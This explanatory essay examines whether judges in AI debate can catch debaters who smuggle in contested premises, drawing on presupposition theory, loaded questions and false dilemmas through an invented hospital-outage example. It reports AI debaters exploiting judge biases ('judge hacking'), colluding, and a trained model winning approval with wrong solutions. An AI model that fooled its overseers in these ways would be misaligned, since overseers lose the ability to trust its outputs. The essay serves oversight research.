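# Can judges in AI debate detect framings that smuggle in contested premises?

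## How AI debate is meant to expose a bad argument

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner, and developers can use the verdicts to train the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. Debate is part of a field called scalable oversight, which looks for ways a weaker supervisor can reliably judge a more capable system.

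AI debate depends on opponents catching each other's errors. Some errors are easy to point out, such as a wrong date or a misquoted document. Smuggled premises are harder. A smuggled premise is a claim that an argument needs and the other side would dispute, but that the debater assumes instead of arguing for. For example, a debater can ask a question that makes sense only if the claim is true, or offer two explanations when there are three. Because the debater never states the premise, an opponent can't simply quote it back to the judge and must first infer it from the wording.

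### Why judges need an opponent's help

Developers train many AI systems by having a person or another model score their answers, then making the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues gave the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip, which anyone can recognise even though nobody could steer the robot through it by hand. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to see, and training then rewards answers that only look right.

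Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe the case of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. An expert would struggle to judge the finished work unaided, because the project involves many choices with several plausible options each, as well as requirements that nobody wrote down. For instance, the agent should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one.

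A judge who hears from only one capable system is in a weak position. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that, in text conversations, AI systems out-persuaded world championship debaters and were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the one-sided situation in a condition they called consultancy. A single expert argues for one of two answers, which has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the system has learned to sound truthful without being so. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that a judge could read as much argument per round as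 in a debate. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions is therefore a fair estimate of what an opponent adds. Later researchers have also used a milder version, open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. In either version, if the consultant smuggles in a premise, only the judge can object.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

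1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater gains exactly what the other loses, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The example in "AI safety via debate" is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. A debate can be short even where the complete reasoning would be enormous, because the judge sees only the one line of argument that two strong opponents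 chose to dispute, not every consideration for and against each place.

In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign the sides, so one debater has to defend a wrong answer. The debater defending the correct answer is called honest and the other dishonest, regardless of what either says.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a debater who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and training should push both towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They presented it as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

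Irving and colleagues also offered a mathematical analogy. Let the judge be a fast algorithm *H* that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With one system and no opponent, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an answer *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1?" With an opponent, the form becomes "is there an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1?", so the answer has to hold up against the best available reply. Each further round adds another layer to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play lets a fast judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. This class includes perfect play in any board game of moderate length. But the proof lets its user choose *H* to suit the problem, so it doesn't show that debate works when wording can sway the judge. Irving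 and colleagues said explicitly that human judges would need testing.

For years debate was studied mostly in theory and small experiments, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train a capable Google model on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another attacked it. The judge voted eight times. The solver's score was its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. When trained without a critic, the model soon learned to win the judge's approval with wrong solutions. Adding a critic largely prevented this. The critic is used only for training, and only the first answer matters once the model is in use, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in the team's blog post of the same title.

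Critics can cheat too, by exploiting the judge's errors to win instead of being right. This is called judge hacking, a term that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) applies to systems that learn to exploit a judge's biases and prior beliefs. Winning with a smuggled premise is a less obvious form of judge hacking.

### A hospital outage

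In an invented example, a hospital's patient-records system stops working for five hours one night. The supplier had installed a software update that evening, and a monitoring program had sent an alert twenty minutes before the failure. The hospital's director, who cannot read server logs, has two AI systems debate whether the night operators caused the outage. Debater A argues that they did, and Debater B argues that they did not. B is right, because a worn-out storage unit failed and the alert had gone to a mailbox that the night shift could not open.

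A says "the operators' failure to heed the warning caused it". B can dispute the causal claim directly, but A has also assumed that a warning reached the operators and that they did nothing about it. Next A says "it was either the update or the operators", and correctly shows that the update worked. These two options leave out the storage unit. Finally A asks "why did they ignore the alert?" B could reply that the operators were busy with an emergency, or that the monitoring program had raised forty false alarms that week. Both replies defend the operators but concede that they saw the alert.

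A never states that the alert arrived. If the debate goes as its designers hope, B points this out, produces the delivery record, and quotes the line showing that the alert went to the storage unit. The director could never have reconstructed the night from the logs, but now only has to read that line.

### What has to go right

For the debate to neutralise A's premise, four conditions must all hold:

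1. The opponent notices the premise and gains by contesting it.
2. The rules leave room to contest it.
3. The judge recognises the objection as sound.
4. The verdict then stops leaning on the premise.

Whether B notices a contested premise depends partly on how capable it is. Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger debater may lie in ways the other cannot refute, and they proposed having the same model play both sides. This makes the debaters equally able, but it probably also gives them the same blind spots. A model that finds "failure to heed the warning" a natural phrase when it argues as A may well overlook the premise when it argues as B. Theorists of debate have worried more about what Li and colleagues call obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater can produce easily and no opponent can refute with reasonable effort. A's premise is easier to challenge, because B can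 check it quickly once it thinks to ask where the alert went.

B must also have an incentive to object. The split reward normally provides one, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both systems try as hard as they can to win, and that misaligned systems could collude. B's incentive also depends on the judge's instructions. Kenton and colleagues' judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Under such a rule, B gains from exposing a bad premise only if the director changes her mind about the operators. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading conduct once an opponent has revealed it, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered.

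The one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran themselves shows how a debate's rules can shut out a sound objection. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that they took turns revealing. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with debate, and the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were the likely reason. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater faced with a 5 that its opponent called an 8 had no way to show the blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

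Word limits do something similar in written debates. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer because a critic with no limit won almost every debate through length alone. They concede that the cap keeps critics from making careful points. With fifty words, B may have to choose between the evidence about the storage unit and an objection to the way A talks. Other rules give debaters more room, such as recursion, which narrows a debate to one disputed claim, and cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent.

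The director then has to see that B is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, note that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and colleagues had already raised the problem of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A director who thinks the night shift is careless may take B's objection as a quibble about wording. Advocates of debate are open about how much they assume here. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists among its key assumptions that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, call human biases an important source of uncertainty about whether truthful arguments will have the advantage.

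Even a judge who accepts the objection may fail to act on it. In the game as designed, one exposed flaw is enough to lose. Irving and colleagues expected that some judges would find this rule unintuitive, since competitive debating instead penalises speakers for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. They imagined a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, but the judge still believes the convincing one. Likewise, the director might agree that no alert reached the night shift and still conclude that the operators should have been more attentive.

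### How the failures add up

Moderate failure rates at each stage compound, as these invented figures show. If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, then all four hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the premise survives in about a third of debates. With rates of 85%, 90%, 80% and 75%, all four hold only 46% of the time, and making the last condition certain would raise that only to 61%. These percentages don't measure the judge's accuracy, since a director who accepts the premise may still find for B on other grounds.

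Training encourages A to smuggle in a premise if doing so raises its win rate. Suppose A wins 40% of debates without the premise, 60% when the premise survives, and 35% when B neutralises it and the director marks A down. If B succeeds with probability *c*, A's win rate with the premise is 0.60 − 0.25*c*, which stays above 40% until *c* reaches 80%. When *c* is 66%, A wins about 44% of the time, so training would teach A to go on smuggling even though B catches it in most debates. For *c* to reach 80%, each of the four conditions would have to hold about 95% of the time.

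Harsher penalties would help. If exposure cut A's win rate to 10%, smuggling in a premise would stop benefiting A once B caught it in 40% of debates. But penalties that severe would also give B a reason to allege smuggled premises where there are none. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' training runs were already writing in bold and capitals about catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

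## How a presupposition brings in a premise without asserting it

Judges can penalise smuggled premises fairly only if they can tell what a debater's wording takes for granted. Linguists and philosophers study this as presupposition. *Presupposing* (Simons, 2010) traces the idea to the logician Gottlob Frege in 1892.

A presupposition is information that a speaker treats as settled in order to say something else. Suppose debater A in the hospital case says "the operators dismissed the warning they received". A asserts something about how the operators responded, but also takes for granted that a warning reached them, when none did.

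### Tests for a presupposition

A sentence entails a claim if the claim has to be true whenever the sentence is. A's sentence entails that the operators received a warning, and it also entails that they decided to do nothing about it. To find out which of these A presupposes, we can change the sentence in three ways:

- **Denial:** "The operators did not dismiss the warning they received."
- **Question:** "Did the operators dismiss the warning they received?"
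- **Condition:** "If the operators dismissed the warning they received, the hospital should retrain them."

None of these commits the speaker to the view that the operators did nothing, but all three still convey that they received a warning. Linguists call this projection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes it as the hallmark of presupposition. The entry also recommends changing the sentence in several ways, because a single change can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "the pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't.

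Another test is whether a hearer could sensibly object by saying "hey, wait a minute". The psychologist Benny Shanon studied such replies in 1976, and the linguist Kai von Fintel took up the test in 2004. Someone who knew nothing of a warning could answer A with "hey, wait a minute, I didn't know they'd received a warning". It would be silly to answer "hey, wait a minute, I didn't know they'd dismissed it", because, as *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* explains, the point of the assertion was to tell the hearer that.

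Presuppositions also differ from conversational implicatures, which hearers infer from a speaker's choice of one wording over another. "Most of the operators dismissed the warning" suggests that some did not. The speaker can withdraw that suggestion by adding "in fact, all of them did". But it is a contradiction to say "the operators dismissed the warning they received, but they received no warning".

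| Kind of meaning | Survives denial, questions and "if" | Speaker can cancel it in a plain statement |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | No | No |
| Presupposition | Usually | No |
| Conversational implicature | No | Yes |

Some things that linguists prefer to classify separately also pass the tests. "The operators, who had received a warning, did nothing" contains a side remark that still stands when the sentence is denied. Potts (2025), in *Presupposition*, therefore advises against following the tests blindly. The classification matters less in a debate, because an ordinary denial leaves the warning unchallenged whether it is presupposed or added as a side remark.

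### Words that trigger presuppositions

Linguists call the words and constructions that introduce presuppositions triggers. These are some common ones, with examples from the outage:

| Trigger | Example | What the speaker takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | "The warning to the night shift was clear." | There was a warning to the night shift. |
| "Stop" | "The operators stopped checking the monitor." | They had been checking it. |
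| "Realise" | "They didn't realise that they could have prevented the failure." | They could have prevented it. |
| "Why" | "Why did they ignore the alert?" | They ignored it. |
| "Again" | "The night shift missed a warning again." | They had missed one before. |
| "After" | "They did nothing after the alert reached them." | The alert reached them. |
| "It was ... who" | "It was the operators who let the system fail." | Somebody let the system fail. |
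| "Too" | "The night shift was careless, too." | Somebody else was careless. |

One short question can contain several triggers. In "why did they ignore the alert?", "the alert" presupposes that there was an alert, which is true. "Ignore" ordinarily suggests that the operators knew about it, and "why" presupposes that they ignored it. Both are false. Debater B has to reject the false parts without rejecting the true one. If B says "there was no alert", A can produce the monitoring program's record and make B look careless.

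Presupposition triggers are so common that a judge can't fault a debater just for presupposing something. The list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is only a small sample, includes names, words such as "every", and adverbs such as "quickly".

Some evidence links presupposition triggers to persuasion. Potts reports a study by Luo, Levin and Jurafsky of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Verbs like "know" and "realise", which presuppose the truth of what follows them, correlated with success in changing people's minds. The pattern could reverse when writers used such verbs to cite their own research. This is only a correlation, and people with better evidence may use "know" more often.

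The word a speaker stresses also affects what they presuppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the linguist David Beaver, in which a teacher warns a student that if the teaching assistant discovers that the student's essay is plagiarized, the dean will hear of it. The teacher seems to treat the plagiarism as a fact if the stress is on "discovers", but may have no view on it if the stress is on "plagiarized". A written debate has no audible stress, so a judge may read a claim as settled when the debater could later say it was only a possibility.

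### The common ground as a set of possible worlds

The tests identify presuppositions but don't explain how they change what a judge believes. The most influential explanation comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. For Stalnaker (1973), presupposition is fundamentally a relation between a person and a proposition the person takes for granted.

The common ground of a conversation is what the parties jointly take for granted. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines a proposition as common ground if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting a proposition means treating it as true, which a person can do for the sake of argument without believing it.

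Information is common ground between people only if they know that they share it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men know, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent them one joint email, her visit would be common ground between them.

Stalnaker represents the common ground as a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be. The set contains every world compatible with what the parties accept, and he calls it the context set. For the outage, we can simplify it to three possibilities:

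| What happened that night | "They dismissed the warning they received" | "They did not dismiss the warning they received" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A warning arrived and they dismissed it | True | False |
| 2. A warning arrived and they acted on it | False | True |
| 3. No warning arrived | Neither | Neither |

The last row follows a definition that goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson. One sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. If no warning arrived, A's sentence is therefore neither true nor false.

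If nobody objects to an assertion, the parties remove from the context set every world in which it is false. If A had asserted "the operators received a warning", A would have been openly proposing to remove world 3, and the director could have asked for evidence.

"They dismissed the warning they received" is neither true nor false in world 3, so the director can't tell from the sentence whether to keep that world. Stalnaker's 1978 account, which Sider summarises in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, therefore requires an assertion to have a truth value in every world in the context set. A presupposition is a condition that the set must meet before the assertion can remove worlds from it. To make sense of A's sentence, the director has to discard world 3 first, and the assertion then removes world 2. A has openly argued against only world 2, but the director has also discarded world 3, which is what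 really happened that night.

### How silence adds the premise

Hearers usually make this preliminary adjustment without noticing. Lewis (1979) named it accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. By his rule, if someone says something that requires a presupposition not already in place, the presupposition comes into existence at that moment, within certain limits and "provided that nobody objects".

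Lewis compared conversation to baseball, but the parties to a conversation tend to adjust the score so that whatever someone has just said counts as a correct move. In baseball, a batter may walk to first base after four balls, and if he walks after three, the umpire doesn't add a fourth to make the walk correct. Lewis noted that the parties to a conversation may also compete over the score, as when each of two debaters tries to get the other to join in presupposing parts of his own case.

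The timing can seem paradoxical, since A's sentence requires a piece of common ground that wasn't there when A began to speak. Von Fintel (2006), in *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?*, answers that the common ground has to meet the requirement when the hearers come to update it, which is after they have heard the sentence. In the hospital debate, the process would go like this:

1. A says "the operators dismissed the warning they received", and everyone knows that everyone has heard it.
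2. The director infers that A regards the arrival of a warning as settled.
3. She has no view of her own, but A has read the logs. B has read them too, and B says nothing.
4. She discards the possibility that no warning arrived.
5. She considers whether A has shown that the operators dismissed the warning.

By the last step, the director is no longer considering the true account. B's silence is probably stronger evidence to her than a friend's silence would be in ordinary conversation, because debate rewards B for finding faults. She can reasonably assume that if B found none, there were none.

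Von Fintel says listeners may go along with an informative presupposition because they have no opinion and trust the speaker to know, or because they think the matter is too unimportant to interrupt for. The director is in the first situation. B may be in the second, if it expects the evidence about the storage unit to win the debate anyway.

Von Fintel also quotes the philosopher Richmond Thomason, who thought accommodation plays an extensive role "at least in informal and noncompetitive conversation". A debate is competitive, which should make B less willing to accommodate presuppositions. But the director isn't competing with anyone, and the result depends on what she believes about the night.

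Listeners readily accommodate a presupposition that fills a gap in what they know, but von Fintel thinks they are unlikely to accommodate one that everyone already takes to be false. If B opens the debate with the delivery record, A will find it much harder to talk about "the warning they received".

Some triggers resist accommodation for another reason. If A opens with "the night shift was careless, too", the director will wonder who else was careless, and assuming that somebody was won't help. Von Fintel explains that the sentence requires another careless party to have already come up in the conversation, and everyone can see that none has.

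Listeners also accommodate a presupposition less readily when it is surprising. Potts contrasts "my dog is energetic" with "my giraffe ate my homework", which might bring a conversation to a halt. Ordinary premises, such as that a warning system warned someone, are therefore likely to be the easiest to smuggle in.

### Why a plain "no" is not enough

Suppose B does respond, but only with "no, they didn't". The denial is true only in world 2, where the operators received a warning and acted on it. B has replaced A's false account with another, and neither of them describes world 3.

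The linguist Irene Heim's version of the model shows how this happens. Write *C* for the context set and *C* + *S* for the worlds that remain after the parties accept a sentence *S*. Heim's rule for denial is:

*C* + not-*S* = *C* − (*C* + *S*)

To process the denial, a hearer first works out which worlds in *C* would remain if the original sentence were accepted, then removes them from *C*. The first step is possible only if the presupposition of *S* holds in every world in *C*, so the denial has the same requirement. Once the director has accommodated the warning, *C* contains worlds 1 and 2. Accepting A's sentence would leave world 1, so denying it leaves world 2.

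In everyday disagreements, people can reject a claim while accepting what it presupposes. In Stalnaker's example, Alice says that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob replies that she doesn't have to, since her sister can take a bus. Bob has rejected Alice's claim, but both of them now take it for granted that she has a sister.

Potts reproduces a police interview about a mass murder at a temple in Phoenix, Arizona. The suspect insisted several times that he had not been there. When the interrogator said that the suspect knew who he had been with, the suspect answered "No I don't". The literal meaning of this answer is only that he didn't know who his companions were. A listener who heard this answer alone could conclude that he had been at the temple with people he couldn't identify.

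A speaker generally has to make a separate move to remove a presupposition. Potts describes such replies as interrupting the conversation to bring the presupposed claim back as a topic. B might say "wait, no warning ever reached them", and the debate would turn from the operators' conduct to where the alert went. The objection uses up some of B's words, and a director waiting to hear about the operators may take it for evasion.

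B can also attach the objection to a denial by saying "they didn't dismiss the warning they received, because they never received one". This sounds slightly odd but is coherent, since speakers can cancel a presupposition that falls under a "not". Without the "because" clause, the director would think B was conceding that they had received a warning.

### Harmless, granted and failed presuppositions

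Ordinary conversation is full of presuppositions that are new to the hearer, so newness alone doesn't make a presupposition smuggling. A person who turns down lunch by saying "I've got to pick up my sister" informs the hearer that she has a sister. The linguist Noel Burton-Roberts used a similar sentence to argue that any theory of presupposition as shared assumptions was "quite simply wrong". Von Fintel's point about timing answers this objection, since the speaker need only expect her hearers to accept the presupposition once she has spoken. They will accept it here because people know whether they have sisters and her hearers have no reason to dispute it.

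A presupposition can be out of place even when the hearer believes it. In an example of von Fintel's that Stalnaker discusses, a daughter tells her father that "my fiancé and I are moving to Seattle next week", when he didn't know she had a fiancé. The father may not doubt the engagement, but he would expect to talk about it, and she mentions it as if he already knew.

A false presupposition can also be harmless. Stalnaker borrows a case from the philosopher Keith Donnellan in which Alice says "the man drinking a martini is a philosopher", and Bob knows the man's glass contains Perrier. Bob may let this pass because Alice mentioned the drink only to pick out the man. He then accepts, for the purposes of the conversation, something he doesn't believe. A debater could likewise let a false detail pass when it doesn't affect the answer, although a judge might mistake this for agreement.

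Now suppose B said earlier in the debate that the operators had received the alert but were busy with an emergency. When A later refers to "the warning they received", A is relying on the common ground. The premise is still false, but B introduced it by mistake, so A hasn't smuggled it in.

Conditional concessions are easier to abuse. B might say "even if a warning had arrived, the storage unit would still have failed", accepting the warning only for that argument. A can fairly reply "if a warning arrived, the operators dismissed it", which doesn't presuppose that one arrived, because the "if" clause supplies the warning. But if A then drops the "if" and refers to "the warning they received", A is treating B's temporary assumption as an admission.

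If no warning arrived, A's sentence may be false, or it may be neither true nor false. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1905, mostly using the sentence "the king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell held that this sentence includes a claim that France has a king, so it is false because France has none. Strawson replied in 1950 that when there is no king, the sentence can fail to be either true or false.

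On Russell's view, B can truthfully call A's sentence false, but a denial using "not" is ambiguous. "The operators did not dismiss the warning they received" can mean that they received a warning and didn't dismiss it, or that there was no warning for them to dismiss. On Strawson's view, if there was no warning, the question of whether they dismissed it doesn't arise. On either view, B needs to reject the sentence and tell the director what is wrong with it.

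The dispute matters for AI debate when the debate question itself contains the presupposition. Suppose the operators received no warning, but the director asks "did the operators dismiss the warning they received?" and assigns one debater "yes" and the other "no". If Russell is right, "no" is correct on one reading and misleading on the other, whereas if Strawson is right, neither answer is correct, so neither debater is the honest one.

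People's judgements about such sentences don't fit either theory neatly. Strawson later conceded that "the exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" seems simply false. Holton (2005) gives the example "the King of France is sitting in that chair", which a listener can reject by looking at the chair. Von Fintel argues that people more readily call a sentence false when they can check it without first settling whether the king exists.

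If he is right, vague presuppositions should be safer for a dishonest debater than specific ones. If A had said "the warning is sitting in the night shift's inbox", the director could have checked the inbox. With "the warning they received", she has nowhere specific to check until B produces the delivery record.

### When a presupposed premise is illegitimate

Von Fintel limits accommodation to adjustments that don't involve "controversial claims that should have been put on the open agenda instead". In a debate, a presupposed premise is therefore illegitimate when it fits the definition of a smuggled premise and the opponent has not already granted it. A judge can check by restating the premise as its own sentence and asking whether the opponent would contest it. B would not contest "the hospital has night operators", but would contest "the operators received a warning".

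The standard can't depend on whether the premise is true, because the director can't read the logs to check. It therefore applies to honest debaters too. If B blames "the worn-out storage unit" before offering any evidence that the unit was worn out, B has smuggled in a premise, even though it is true. B can avoid this by presenting the evidence first. If A then doesn't contest the evidence, or tries to rebut it and fails, B may use the phrase freely.

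## Loaded questions, false dilemmas and loaded words

Philosophers named some ways of smuggling in a premise long before linguists studied presupposition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the complex question (or loaded question), the false dilemma and begging the question as fallacies of "illegitimate presumption". A fallacy, on the traditional definition, is an argument that seems better than it is. But all of these forms have honest uses, and often the same words are fair in one debate and unfair in another, so a judge who marked down every debater who used one would sometimes penalize fair arguments.

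### Loaded questions

One ancient loaded question is "have you lost your horns?" Answering yes admits to having had horns, and answering no admits to still having them. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton retells a story about the Greek philosopher Alexinus, who asked another philosopher whether he had stopped beating his father. The man answered "I was not beating him and have not stopped", and Alexinus insisted on a plain yes or no.

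Walton (1999), in *The Fallacy of Many Questions*, calls a question loaded if every direct answer would commit the respondent to a proposition they were not already committed to. For example, anyone who answers "when did you stop cheating on your income tax returns?" with a date concedes that they cheated.

This definition is wide enough to cover innocent mistakes. *Many Questions*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation from the French language-research laboratory ICAR, gives the example of a speaker who asks "how was your weekend by the sea?" and hears that the other person had to postpone it. The question was loaded in Walton's sense, but the correction took one sentence and nobody gained from the error. In a debate, the loaded questions that matter are those whose presupposition the other side would dispute.

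A loaded question asks only one thing, but it carries an unspoken statement. The traditional name, "fallacy of many questions", suggests instead that the trouble comes from asking several things at once. Walton gives "will you pick up Fred and deliver him to the university at three o'clock?" as a question with several parts and nothing wrong with it. *Questions, Presuppositions and Fallacies* cites the logician Lennart Åqvist, who objected to the name in 1965.

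A loaded question shifts the burden of proof, which normally falls on whoever makes a claim. If debater A had asserted that the operators ignored the alert, A would have had to give the director evidence. By asking why they ignored it, A leaves debater B to explain their behaviour, and if B has no good explanation, A seems to have won a point that A never argued for. Even if B replies that the operators never saw the alert, the director may now expect B to prove it. B has the delivery record, but without it B would have to prove a negative, when A should have had to show that the alert arrived.

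Whether a loaded question is unfair depends on what the respondent has already granted. Walton's tax question is reasonable in court if the witness has just admitted to cheating. Pilgram and Polcar (2007), in *Questioning the fallacy of many questions*, make the same point about asking a known wife-beater whether he has stopped. In the outage debate, the judge has to look back through the transcript:

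| Earlier in the debate | Is "why did they ignore the alert?" fair? |
|---|---|
| B conceded that the operators saw the alert and chose to do nothing. | Yes |
| A produced a log showing this, and B had a chance to dispute it but did not. | Yes |
| A claimed it, and B disputed the claim. | Not until A has supported it |
| Nobody had mentioned it. | No |

Courts have long experience with such questions, because cross-examiners have good reasons to limit a witness's answers. Macagno and Walton (2010) write in *Dichotomies and Oppositions in Legal Argumentation* that a cross-examiner may not presuppose facts the witness hasn't admitted, or offer a false choice. In their example from the O. J. Simpson murder trial, a defence lawyer questioned Detective Fuhrman about a bloody glove. Fuhrman had agreed that he took a colleague, Vannatter, to see it, but was vague about what he said on the way. The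 lawyer asked whether he had shared his observations about the glove or remained silent. The question presupposed only the trip, which Fuhrman had already described, and it made evasion harder. It left out the possibility that he had talked about something else, but he was free to say so. He replied that he could have shared his observations but didn't specifically recall.

Walton describes a much worse case, from an American television report. A police investigator asked a young man with an intellectual disability, "Where did you hide the murder weapon, in the field or the chimney?" The young man had not admitted to having a weapon, but he was under pressure and wanted to please, so he said the chimney. The police found nothing there, and it later turned out that he had been nowhere near the scene at the time of the murder.

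B can usually answer a loaded question by rejecting the premise and giving the reason, as it would with any other false presupposition. For some questions, a direct answer is enough. The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Francisca Snoeck Henkemans gave "who have you quarreled with today?" as an example of the fallacy, but Lander University's logic teaching page, *Complex Question*, points out that "I have not quarreled with anyone today" is a perfectly good answer. B can likewise answer "who ignored the alert?" with "nobody". "Why did they ignore the alert?" has no such answer, so "why" and "when" questions are probably more useful to a dishonest debater than "who" questions.

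Some settings prevent the respondent from rejecting a presupposition. Walton's examples include a multiple-choice exam without a "none of the above" option, and a parliamentary vote in which members must accept or reject several measures together. A questioner can also try to impose such a restriction, as President Clinton did at a public meeting on race in 1997. When a participant argued that the real issue was "racial preferences", Clinton asked whether the participant favoured abolishing the army's affirmative-action programme "that produced Colin Powell", and demanded a yes or no. A critic of the programme might have wanted to dispute that it had produced Powell, but could not do so by answering yes or no.

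### False dilemmas

When A says "it was either the update or the operators" and then shows that the update worked, the argument runs:

1. The cause was the update or the operators.
2. The cause was not the update.
3. Therefore, the cause was the operators.

Logicians call this form a disjunctive syllogism, and it is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. Doctors reason this way when they narrow down a diagnosis. *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism* (Tomić, 2021) gives the example of a patient whose symptoms indicate either COVID-19 or seasonal influenza. A laboratory test rules out COVID-19, so the patient has influenza. This is a good argument if the symptoms fit only those two illnesses.

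A's argument fails because its first premise is false, since the list leaves out the storage unit. Tomić gives a similar example, which argues that a physician must prescribe pills or a patient's symptoms will remain, and that the symptoms must not remain, so the physician should prescribe pills. Once we add other treatments, such as exercise or coaching to reduce stress, the conclusion no longer follows.

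Some philosophers think this shows a fault in the argument's logical form. Conces and Walters argued in 2023 that the real argument includes the missing option, which makes it invalid. Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replies that adding the option produces a different argument and that the original remains valid. Conces and Walters's method could turn any valid argument into a fallacy by adding an option to one of its premises. Tomić seems right, so B has to attack the claim that the list is complete. If B accuses A of faulty logic instead, A can truthfully answer that the logic is fine.

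Tomić also reserves the name "false dilemma" for arguments in which each option leads to a bad result. In the outage debate, A might say, "Either they read the alert and ignored it, or they weren't checking their messages. Either way, they were careless." Again this leaves out an option, that the operators checked their messages and found no alert. Many textbooks call both kinds of argument false dilemmas, and the reply to both is the same when the problem is a missing option.

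A list of two options is complete if they are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. It is incomplete if they are contraries, meaning that they can't both be true but could both be false. Macagno and Walton give the example of a pen. "This pen is black" and "this pen is not black" are contradictories, whereas "this pen is black" and "this pen is green" are contraries, because the pen could be red.

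| Pair of statements | Can both be true? | Can both be false? | Does disproving one prove the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The alert reached the night shift." / "The alert did not reach the night shift." | No | No | Yes |
| "The update alone caused the outage." / "The operators alone caused the outage." | No | Yes | No |
| "The update was faulty." / "The operators were careless." | Yes | Yes | No |

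The first pair are contradictories and the second are contraries. The third pair are neither, because the hospital could have had both a faulty update and careless operators on the same night.

People easily mistake contraries for contradictories when the words are familiar opposites. "It isn't hot, so it's cold" doesn't follow, because the weather could be mild. But we can infer from the truth of one contrary that the other is false. Macagno and Walton give an example from Cicero, in which a man accused of a murder in Rome shows that he was in Athens that day.

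B could misuse this kind of inference. Suppose B proves that the storage unit failed and concludes that the operators were not to blame. That follows only if the unit's failure was enough by itself. If the operators could have switched to a backup, both causes may have contributed. Tomić calls this mistake affirming a disjunct, which means arguing "A or B, A, so not B" when both could be true. An honest debater with strong evidence for one cause can easily make it.

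Adding "not" to one of the options doesn't always make a choice fair, either. Later in the Simpson trial, the lawyer asked Fuhrman whether he had been "looking or not looking for a sharp object". Fuhrman said he couldn't answer yes or no. Macagno and Walton treat this as a false dichotomy, because he had already said that he was looking for anything unusual without knowing what. But it seems that one of the two options must be true, so the fault is arguably that "looking for a sharp object" is ambiguous. It can mean searching for one in particular, or being ready to notice one. Fuhrman eventually separated these meanings by saying that he hadn't been specifically looking for a knife but would have seized one if he had found it.

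### What a missing option does to the probabilities

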